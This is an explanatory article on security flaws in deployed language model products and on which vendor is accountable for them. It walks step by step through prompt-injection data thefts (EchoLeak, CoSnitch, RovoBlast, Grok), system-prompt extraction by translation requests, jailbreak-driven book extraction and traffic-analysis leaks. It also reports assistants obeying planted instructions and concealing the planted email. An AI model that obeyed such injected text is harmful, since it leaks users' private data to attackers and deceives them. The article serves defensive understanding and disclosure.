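# Security vulnerabilities in deployed large language model systems and vendor accountability

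## What a deployed language model system is and who supplies its parts

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that generates output by predicting the next words. On its own it can only turn text into more text. A deployed language model system is the product a company builds around such a model. Its software collects a user's question, fetches relevant documents, passes everything to the model, and then shows the reply or acts on it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attacks on these products, lists email assistants, customer-support chatbots, coding agents and browser agents among them. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send mail or run code, and act over several steps.

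Security researchers keep finding ways to make deployed language model systems leak data or act for an attacker. Vendors have confirmed some of these attacks, including EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim. It is harder than with ordinary software to decide who should have prevented such a flaw and who should fix it, because several organisations supply the system's parts.

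The model provider trains the language model and offers it to others. The application vendor builds and sells a product on top of it. The deployer is the organisation that buys or configures the product and connects it to its own data. Often a connector or plugin maker also supplies software that links the assistant to an outside service. One company can hold several of these roles. Microsoft, for instance, sells Copilot, and according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), it has also begun to run some features on its own models.

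### One request through an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a convenient example because Microsoft documents how it works in some detail. The assistant appears in a side pane in Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. In an example from Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*, an employee asks it to create a ticket in Jira, a task tracker made by Atlassian, for the changes that Jim outlined in his last email.

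That sentence is the user message, the only text in the process that the employee writes. The model receives it along with standing instructions from the application vendor, known as the system prompt, which users usually cannot see. Microsoft describes adding further instructions to a user's request to get a more specific response, and calls the result an enriched prompt.

Next the assistant has to find Jim's email. According to Microsoft, Copilot can draw on the user's mail, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches. Software on Microsoft's side runs the search and, as Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains, adds the results to the prompt behind the scenes. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The vendor wrote the search, but the deployer controls what it can reach. Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the signed-in user already has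 permission to open, and the customer's administrators manage those permissions. If a company has left its salary files open to all staff, Copilot can read them on behalf of any employee.

Permissions control who can read a document, regardless of who wrote it. Jim wrote this email, but anyone who knows the employee's address can send text to the same mailbox, and a stranger who does so is neither a customer nor a supplier of anyone in the chain.

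The model now receives everything together as its context, which is all the text it reads before it answers. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and the results of earlier tool calls. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Vendors express this in their documents as a ranking of authority. The model trainer's hard rules come first, then the platform's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's message, while retrieved documents and tool results have no authority. The ranking differs somewhat between vendors, and it describes how a model should behave. In practice, any text in the context can influence what the model does next, and Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models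 failed to separate instructions from data reliably.

It can be hard to tell which model reads Jim's email in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In July, OpenAI published *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). By September, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) described a version that offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with either the user or Copilot choosing between them.

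The computers that run the models vary too. By default, Copilot uses OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in its Azure data centres, but Berry (2026) reports that since June 2026 OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle some requests. OpenAI then acts as a subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms. Anthropic is also a subprocessor.

The deployer has some control over which companies handle its data, mostly through default settings. Microsoft turns Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers and off in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom. An administrator can reverse either setting. For the models that OpenAI operates, Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* told administrators that the switch would start in the off position on 9 July 2026. By 24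 July, Berry writes, Microsoft had enabled those models for eligible commercial customers. The set of companies handling a firm's mail could therefore have changed within about two weeks without its administrator noticing.

According to Microsoft, Copilot processes the model's reply before showing it to the user. It may search the user's data again, runs security, privacy and "responsible AI" checks, and generates commands. In the Jira example, the command is a tool call, a structured request for a new ticket with a description and a due date. The connector sends it to Jira, and Jira's response can enter the context as more data. The connector's maker controls which operations it offers and how it treats the text it receives.

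The deployer can restrict which outside add-ons its staff may use, but according to the vendor blog ChangePilot, agents from outside publishers are available to every Copilot user until an administrator limits them. Finally, Microsoft's software shows the employee a confirmation and stores the exchange in the chat history.

### Vulnerabilities, attacks and mistakes

Only some failures along this path count as security vulnerabilities. The usual definition comes from the CVE Program, which keeps the international public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so odd behaviour with no such effect does not qualify. A stranger who reads Jim's email harms its confidentiality, someone who gets the assistant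 to file a false ticket harms integrity, and someone who stops the assistant from working harms availability.

The definition also roughly separates the vendor's choices from the customer's. Under the same rules, an insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes later should not.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two attacks on language model products that are easy to confuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own content rules. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using his term for jailbreaks. He had chosen it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a user's text runs as a database command. maxime.sh's *Prompt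 Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, in which an injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, while a jailbreak needs only a model with safety filters.

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking in nearly the same way, and add that the categories overlap without either containing the other. A user who tricks a support bot into recommending a competitor has injected an instruction but not jailbroken the model, because the trick breaks only the application's rules. Coaxing a model through role-play when it has no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, since there are no application instructions to inject into. Their survey also separates direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in a document, email or web page that someone else's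 assistant reads. The terms are still used loosely. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* points out that OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many companies follow, groups jailbreaking with prompt injection in its 2025 list.

For accountability, it helps to ask who is attacking whom and what the victim loses. Vendors' policies suggest that they sort reports in much this way. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the rules under which 264 AI vendors accept reports of flaws. Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI-specific problems, and the researchers counted how often those 48 listed each type of problem as in scope or out of scope.

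| Problem | Who acts against whom | What is lost | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Usually an outsider against the user; sometimes the user against the application vendor | Private data, or control over what the assistant does | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreak | The user against the model's content rules | The provider's limits on what the model writes | 3 | 8 |
| Data leakage | An attacker, or nobody at all, against the owner of the data | Confidentiality | 4 | 2 |
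| Wrong answer ("hallucination") | Nobody | Accuracy | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and the labels overlap because leakage is an outcome and injection is one of several ways to cause it. For flaws that vendors described by their effect, such as access to another customer's data, Piao and colleagues found nine mentions in scope and none out of scope. Vendors tend to exclude jailbreaks partly because, as Google put it in a passage Piao and colleagues quote, a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

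Calling an attack a prompt injection does not settle whether it qualifies for Google's AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections and jailbreaks were outside the programme's scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reported that Google's list of qualifying bugs includes an injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Presumably this injection qualifies because it harms someone other than the person who writes it. OpenAI (2026) made the distinction more explicit when it started a bounty for safety problems in March. It pays for attacker text that hijacks another person's agent at least half the time, and it excludes jailbreaks.

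A wrong answer can be an ordinary mistake or the result of an attack. If a model misreads Jim's due date, it has made a mistake, and nobody has exploited anything. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, gives an example of an attack: hidden text on a website biases an agent's opinion while it shops for its user. This is a loss of integrity, because someone has tampered with the product's output. An ordinary mistake could produce the same poor recommendation, and the user may not be able to tell from the screen which has happened.

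### What vendor accountability means

In the same statement, Stuckey hoped that people would one day trust OpenAI's browser agent as they would trust a competent colleague. Willison objected that a colleague who abuses such trust faces social consequences, while an AI system cannot be held accountable for its actions. Someone else must therefore answer for them, most obviously the company that sells the product. Vendor accountability comprises the duties to test the product for flaws, accept outsiders' reports of flaws, repair them, tell customers, and pay for harm. The law imposes some of these duties in some places, while others rest on a contract or only on the vendor's own promise.

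All five are hard to assign once the parts come from different companies. Suppose the latest email under Jim's name comes from a stranger. It contains an instruction for the assistant, invisible to the employee, to copy figures from a confidential budget into the ticket. The model copies the figures, and the connector posts the ticket to a Jira project that outside contractors, including the stranger, can read.

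The provider's model treated a line in someone's email as an instruction. Microsoft's software had placed that line beside the employee's request and then let the resulting command through its checks. The employer had given the employee access to the budget and had allowed the connector, whose maker published the text as it arrived. The provider, Microsoft, the employer and the connector's maker could each argue, with some justification, that a little more care by one of the others would have stopped the leak.

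Testing for this in advance is difficult because the provider cannot know which mailboxes and connectors a customer will attach to its model, and Microsoft cannot know every customer's permissions. Outside researchers face another difficulty because OpenAI requires anyone who tests its products for risks from the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. Whether a researcher can test the whole chain may therefore depend on the connector maker's terms as well as the vendor's.

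If the researcher finds the flaw, it is not clear who should receive the report. Piao and colleagues note that many applications use models that the application vendor does not control, and that outsiders cannot always see this dependency. They found that 48% of model providers had a disclosure policy that covered AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. They recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or disclose which models they use. The ability to repair flaws is also divided among firms. Microsoft can filter what reaches an outside provider's model and restrict what the model may trigger, but only the provider can retrain the model, and neither can rewrite another firm's connector.

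Microsoft publishes notices when it changes models. On Microsoft's own blog, tannerbriggs (2025), in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, advised customers against a new risk assessment after a model change, arguing that data handling and the surrounding safety systems stay the same and that Microsoft runs its own security tests. This argument is fair about where data goes but weak about injection because, as Damianakis and Psounis observe, a model's particular weaknesses depend more on its family and training than on how capable it is. A replacement might ignore the line in the false email, or obey one that its predecessor ignored. The post's account of data handling was also soon out of date. It described OpenAI as outside Microsoft's processing boundary and not a subprocessor, but ten months later OpenAI was a subprocessor.

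To work out who pays for the loss, the employer would probably start with its contracts. When OpenAI or Anthropic acts as a Microsoft subprocessor, Microsoft's data protection terms apply and the customer deals with Microsoft. Some other AI companies serve Microsoft's customers as "independent processors" under their own terms, and Microsoft's protections then do not apply. Both arrangements assign responsibility for handling the data, but neither settles how much of the loss is due to the model following the stranger's instruction and how much to the employer letting the connector post where the stranger could read it.

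## How hidden instructions lead to stolen data

In the false email example, the assistant copied a confidential budget into a ticket because it obeyed a line that a stranger had written. Nobody has yet built a model that reliably obeys the employee and ignores the email, mainly because of the way a model receives its text.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

The system prompt, the user's message and Jim's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each new token from the whole sequence. Vendors can put markers around the email, and model providers can train a model to give little weight to commands inside such markers. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey those commands.

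Ordinary mail adds to the difficulty. An email about product changes is probably full of requests, such as to move a deadline or ask the design team for new icons. The assistant has to use those requests to write the ticket the employee wants, but ignore a request to add figures from the budget, which may look much the same.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article starts with SQL injection, an attack on websites that build a command in SQL, a database language, by joining their own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that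 text as a value, even if it is valid SQL.

A prompt does not separate instructions from data. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Willison had made the same comparison six months earlier in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writing that models cannot take the source of their tokens into account because the software joins everything together, as in a classic SQL injection. They agree about the cause, but David C objects that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix.

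David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. The office assistant fits this description because it can open the budget and the stranger cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fully repair a language model. Designers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the model can then do. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

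This argument applies to current models, and it does not imply that every injection succeeds. Future models may be better at keeping instructions and data apart. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, pointed to research on this in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). But he too blamed the basic design, in which agents handle trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process".

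The history of SQL injection suggests what may happen if companies build systems before securing them. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protection against these attacks. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow now that companies are adding generative AI to most applications.

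### Three conditions for data theft

Kai Greshake and colleagues defined indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits them with showing that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its system rules.

An attacker who can do this controls a chatbot but does not necessarily have any data. Willison argues that theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". In the ticket example, the budget was the private data, the false email was the malicious text, and the Jira project that the stranger could read was the way to send data out.

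Removing any one of these three capabilities would have prevented the theft. Without access to the budget, the assistant would have had no figures to copy. If it had not read mail from outside the company, it would not have received the stranger's instruction. If the connector could post only to projects restricted to employees, the figures would still have ended up in the wrong place, but the stranger could not have seen them.

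The first two remedies would leave an office assistant of little use, because it could not read private files or incoming mail. Blocking the routes by which data leaves is therefore an attractive alternative, but data can also leave by routes that nobody designed for that purpose. *RovoBlast* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, mentions an attack on an assistant that had no internet access. The data escaped through trusted services and the normal behaviour of the user's browser.

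Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to make a payment or give bad advice may not need any private data.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions when Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives a first-hand account of the attack. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed it from public material for their case study and did not reproduce it. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company, only the ability to email an employee.

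The email was plain text, with no malware for a mail filter to find. Microsoft had a classifier, a separate program meant to spot prompt injections before they reach the model. It missed this one because the instructions were worded like a business request to the recipient. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot looks for material relevant to the question, and an attacker cannot know what an employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email covering several common workplace topics, and in their tests Copilot retrieved it for a variety of questions. Copilot then placed this stranger's email in the same context as the company's internal documents, which Reddy and Gujral identify as a failure of least privilege, the principle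 that a component should have only the access its task needs.

The model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address belonging to the attacker. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the company caused the model to use data from inside it. Willison saw no need for a new term because he thinks prompt injection has always worked this way. Copilot normally cites the documents behind its answers, which might have alerted the employee, but the email asked its reader not to mention the email, and Copilot complied.

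The data still had to leave the company. Copilot wrote its replies in Markdown, a simple notation that software converts into formatted text, links and images. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from these replies, but it missed links written in a less common form. The employee would have had to click a link, so the researchers got Copilot to insert an image instead, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page. The browser's request would carry the stolen data in the image's address.

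Another safeguard was the content security policy, Microsoft's list of sites from which the browser could load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read the data in the log. According to Reddy and Gujral, the result looked to the employee like a broken link or image.

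Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot as usual. The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched to answer the victim's question.

Several of these failures had little to do with AI. A filter that misses an alternative notation and an approved site that forwards requests anywhere are familiar web security mistakes, and Microsoft could fix both without making the model better at recognising instructions. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, neither administrator settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack. Tighter file permissions would have limited what an attacker could steal, but would not have stopped the attack. Most of the responsibility for this flaw therefore falls on Microsoft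 as the application vendor.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. By the end of that month Microsoft had deployed a fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

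Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the common severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025).

No attack on a real customer is known. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, only three days after the flaw became public. Outsiders cannot inspect Microsoft's logs, but any stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so the company was presumably well placed to look for traces.

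Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. "Real-world" means that the product was real, not that there was a victim. Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". The advance was that it needed no click and worked against a widely used office assistant.

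### Similar flaws in 2026

Microsoft's repair blocked one method of attack on one product, and in August 2026 researchers published similar attacks on three other assistants. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. Varonis also found RovoBlast in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

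| Product | What the victim had to do | What could leak | Was it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | Click a link that opened Copilot | Mail, files and calendar entries from connected accounts; chat history | Yes, on 18 August 2026, after a report in December 2025 |
| Atlassian Rovo (RovoBlast) | Click a link that opened Rovo | Company data in Jira, Confluence and connected services | Yes, by 10 August 2026 |
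| Grok | Ask Grok to summarise a web page | Name, rough location, subscription tier and the user's prompts in that conversation | Not by 19 August 2026, after a report on 3 June |

The CoSnitch link led to Microsoft's real Copilot site and contained a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the page loaded, using the account of whoever had clicked. The prompt could make Copilot search the victim's connected mailbox, write what it found into a web address and open that address as though to summarise a page. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers had learned how to make prompts run automatically by repeatedly asking Copilot why this was impossible.

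Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8. The fix came about eight months after the flaw was reported, a considerably longer wait than for EchoLeak.

The link attack relied less than EchoLeak did on the model confusing data with instructions. The attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's message, so even a model that ignored every command in its data would probably have followed it. The mistake was in the surrounding software, which ran a prompt the user had not written. An application vendor can fix that without a better model.

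Varonis also found a way into Copilot that did rely on the confusion. If a user asked for a summary of a web page containing hidden text, Copilot could save the attacker's instructions in its memory, which it consults in later conversations. Changing the password did not remove them, so the user had to find and delete the entry. In a test, the researchers used the memory to make Copilot describe a security flaw as harmless. This loss of integrity can continue long after the user has left the page.

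RovoBlast began with the same kind of link as CoSnitch. Rovo searches Atlassian's products, including Jira, and can search services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace if the customer connects them. The data left through Rovo's research agent, which can visit websites over several steps without asking the user. Atlassian offers the agent for gathering information, but its requests to websites can also send data out.

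Varonis determined what Rovo could access partly by asking Rovo. A model's description of its own access can be wrong, so Rovo's answers are weak evidence that it could access any particular service, but the researchers did get it to retrieve and summarise sensitive company data. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that victims saw no warning or request for confirmation. Customers cannot fully remove Rovo from their Atlassian products, so even those who did not want it could have been exposed.

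Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Aim Labs found EchoLeak, had another data-theft flaw in 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft assigned it a CVE number in June, about a year after EchoLeak became public. As with CoSnitch, the victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site.

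The Grok attack is closer to EchoLeak because the victim only has to make an ordinary request. The instructions on the web page were encrypted, so filters that scan text could not read them. Grok decrypted the instructions with its code-execution tool and followed them. It wrote the user's details and prompts into a web address and opened that address, which sent the data to the attacker.

Adversa AI believes that Grok trusted the decrypted text more because it came from a program Grok had just run. That is plausible, but the demonstration shows only that the attack worked, which is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the filters failed to detect the text. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had already described a similar leak from Grok, in which the instructions arrived in an image and three consenting users had their data leaked at the first attempt. Ars Technica's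 *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the 2026 attack still worked when the article appeared on 20 August.

The way the data left had also changed since EchoLeak, where the victim's browser requested the image. In CoSnitch, RovoBlast and the Grok attack, the assistant opened the attacker's address itself, so a list of approved image sites in the browser would not have helped. ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, worked the same way. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the provider's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on a company's computers. The vendor may therefore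 have the only record of such a theft.

### What is known of criminal use

EchoLeak, CoSnitch, RovoBlast and the Grok attack were all demonstrations by researchers. Aim Security, Varonis and Adversa AI also sell products that protect against such attacks, which gives them a reason to describe the danger vividly. The fixes by Microsoft and Atlassian confirm that their products had real flaws, but are not evidence that a criminal had used those flaws.

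Reports of criminal activity became more specific in the summer of 2026. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This kind of attack needs an agent that reads the page and can make payments, but it doesn't need the victim's private data or a way to send it out. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

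Both reports are good evidence that criminals are attempting these attacks, but hidden text on a website does not show that any agent has paid, and a tool under development may never work well. An Infosecurity Magazine headline about prompt injection on 5 August still referred to "Limited Incidents". Researchers have begun to look for planted instructions more systematically. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) examines how common they are, what techniques they use and what the people who plant them want.

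A small number of known incidents is hard to interpret because a successful theft can leave little for the victim to notice. The email used in EchoLeak was written so that Copilot would not mention it in its answer. According to Varonis, the change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that security tools would flag. Attackers may be easier to catch before they succeed. David C expects them to usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a company that records failed tool calls could notice the early attempts.

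Companies can also inject prompts for purposes they consider legitimate. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the company had used prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud did this as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop.

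## Other leaks, from the model and from the software around it

EchoLeak and the Grok attack worked because an assistant read text that a stranger had planted. Assistants also leak information without planted text. Sometimes a user only has to ask the right question, and sometimes an outsider can learn what a conversation is about by watching network traffic.

### Secrets in system prompts

Application vendors sometimes put confidential material, such as business rules or a database password, in a system prompt. OWASP advises against this because anyone who can chat with the product can try to get the model to repeat its instructions. These attempts often succeed. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites public collections of the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin.

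Earlier studies of this kind tested between two and ten models. Serpa and colleagues tested 363 in a study they call Nevan. They took the models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface, removed duplicates and froze the list on 6 October 2026. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

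The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50. It could not test the other 17, some of which produced only audio or were no longer available. It therefore succeeded with 82% of the whole list, or 86% of the models it could test.

Most of these models revealed the code easily. A single message asking for a French translation of the instructions was enough for 116 of them, and another 67 revealed it when asked to put the instructions into simpler English. Presumably the model processes such a request as an ordinary language task and copies the code along with everything else. The researchers tried French first and stopped testing each model once it had leaked the code, so the counts don't show that French works better than other languages.

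Many of the newest models did not leak the code, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all leaked it. Roughly 2,700 further conversations, mostly with the models that had gone longest without leaking it, produced only one more leak. Providers seem to have made progress, though not steadily, since GPT-5.1 leaked the code and the older GPT-5 did not.

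The code had no meaning, and a model might guard something labelled as a customer's password more carefully. The researchers also tested models without the filters that a finished product may have. On the other hand, a model that kept the code had withstood only the attempts they made. None of this weakens their main advice, which is to keep secrets out of the system prompt. A model provider can only make leaks rarer, but the application vendor can follow this advice on its own, because its software can log in to a database without showing the model the password.

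### Memorised training data

A model can also reveal text from its training data. The attacker needs an ordinary account and, for some models, a jailbreak. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue with the exact original text, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

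They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These were their results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of asking for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter was also an extreme case. Most of their attempts to extract books still in copyright recovered 10% of the text or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

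Matching text does not by itself prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that models can produce real passages that did not appear verbatim in their training data, and recommends comparing the results with those for texts the model cannot have seen. Ahmed and colleagues included one such text, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it. Some of the passages they recovered from other books were thousands of words long, so memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation.

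The researchers reported their findings to all four providers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own chat product, but the researchers do not attribute this to their report. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. These results may not apply to later models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns against generalising even about a single model, and notes that the software around a model also affects whether memorised text reaches the user.

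A published novel is not confidential, so this leak harms the copyright holder rather than anyone's privacy. Models can leak personal data in the same way. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent a blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, a small, old open model. On average, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the model's training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. Much of what open models repeat is less sensitive, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists software licences, standard code and wiki pages among the typical examples. None of these studies shows a current commercial assistant revealing private data.

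The model provider is best placed to prevent this leak because it chooses the training data and can remove personal details before training. An application vendor can filter the model's replies, but a deployer has little influence over what the model has memorised. The people whose details are leaked may not be customers of any of these companies, so they may have no contract to rely on.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

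An eavesdropper may be able to tell what an encrypted conversation is about without reading it. Assistants usually send a reply a few words at a time so that the user does not have to wait for all of it. Encryption hides the words, but the length of each encrypted packet is the length of its contents plus a fixed amount. The packet sizes and the time between packets form a pattern that varies with the reply. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record that pattern.

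In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much such a pattern reveals. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 models, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on wordings left out of training. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored at least 97% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation.

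Few people ask a chatbot about money laundering, and an eavesdropper looking for a rare topic would normally get many false alarms. For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an attacker could still find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. They extrapolated from a controlled test on one topic, and real traffic is messier. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

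The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several did not answer despite repeated attempts to reach them. Microsoft praised an "industry-wide response" in its blog post about the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), and did not mention the refusals.

OpenAI's protection adds random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, which disguises the packet sizes. Microsoft adopted the same method, and Mistral a similar one. On one model hosted by Microsoft, the padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who were assessing their own company's fix, think an attack on padded replies is probably not practical with current techniques. Their own figures leave some doubt. The classifier scored slightly lower, 91.2%,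 on Claude 3 Haiku without this padding, yet they projected that an attacker could still find one in twenty of the target conversations with no false alarms.

Both the problem and the remedy had precedents. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The network company Cloudflare responded that March by adding random padding to its own AI products, more than a year before OpenAI and Microsoft did so in response to Whisper Leak.

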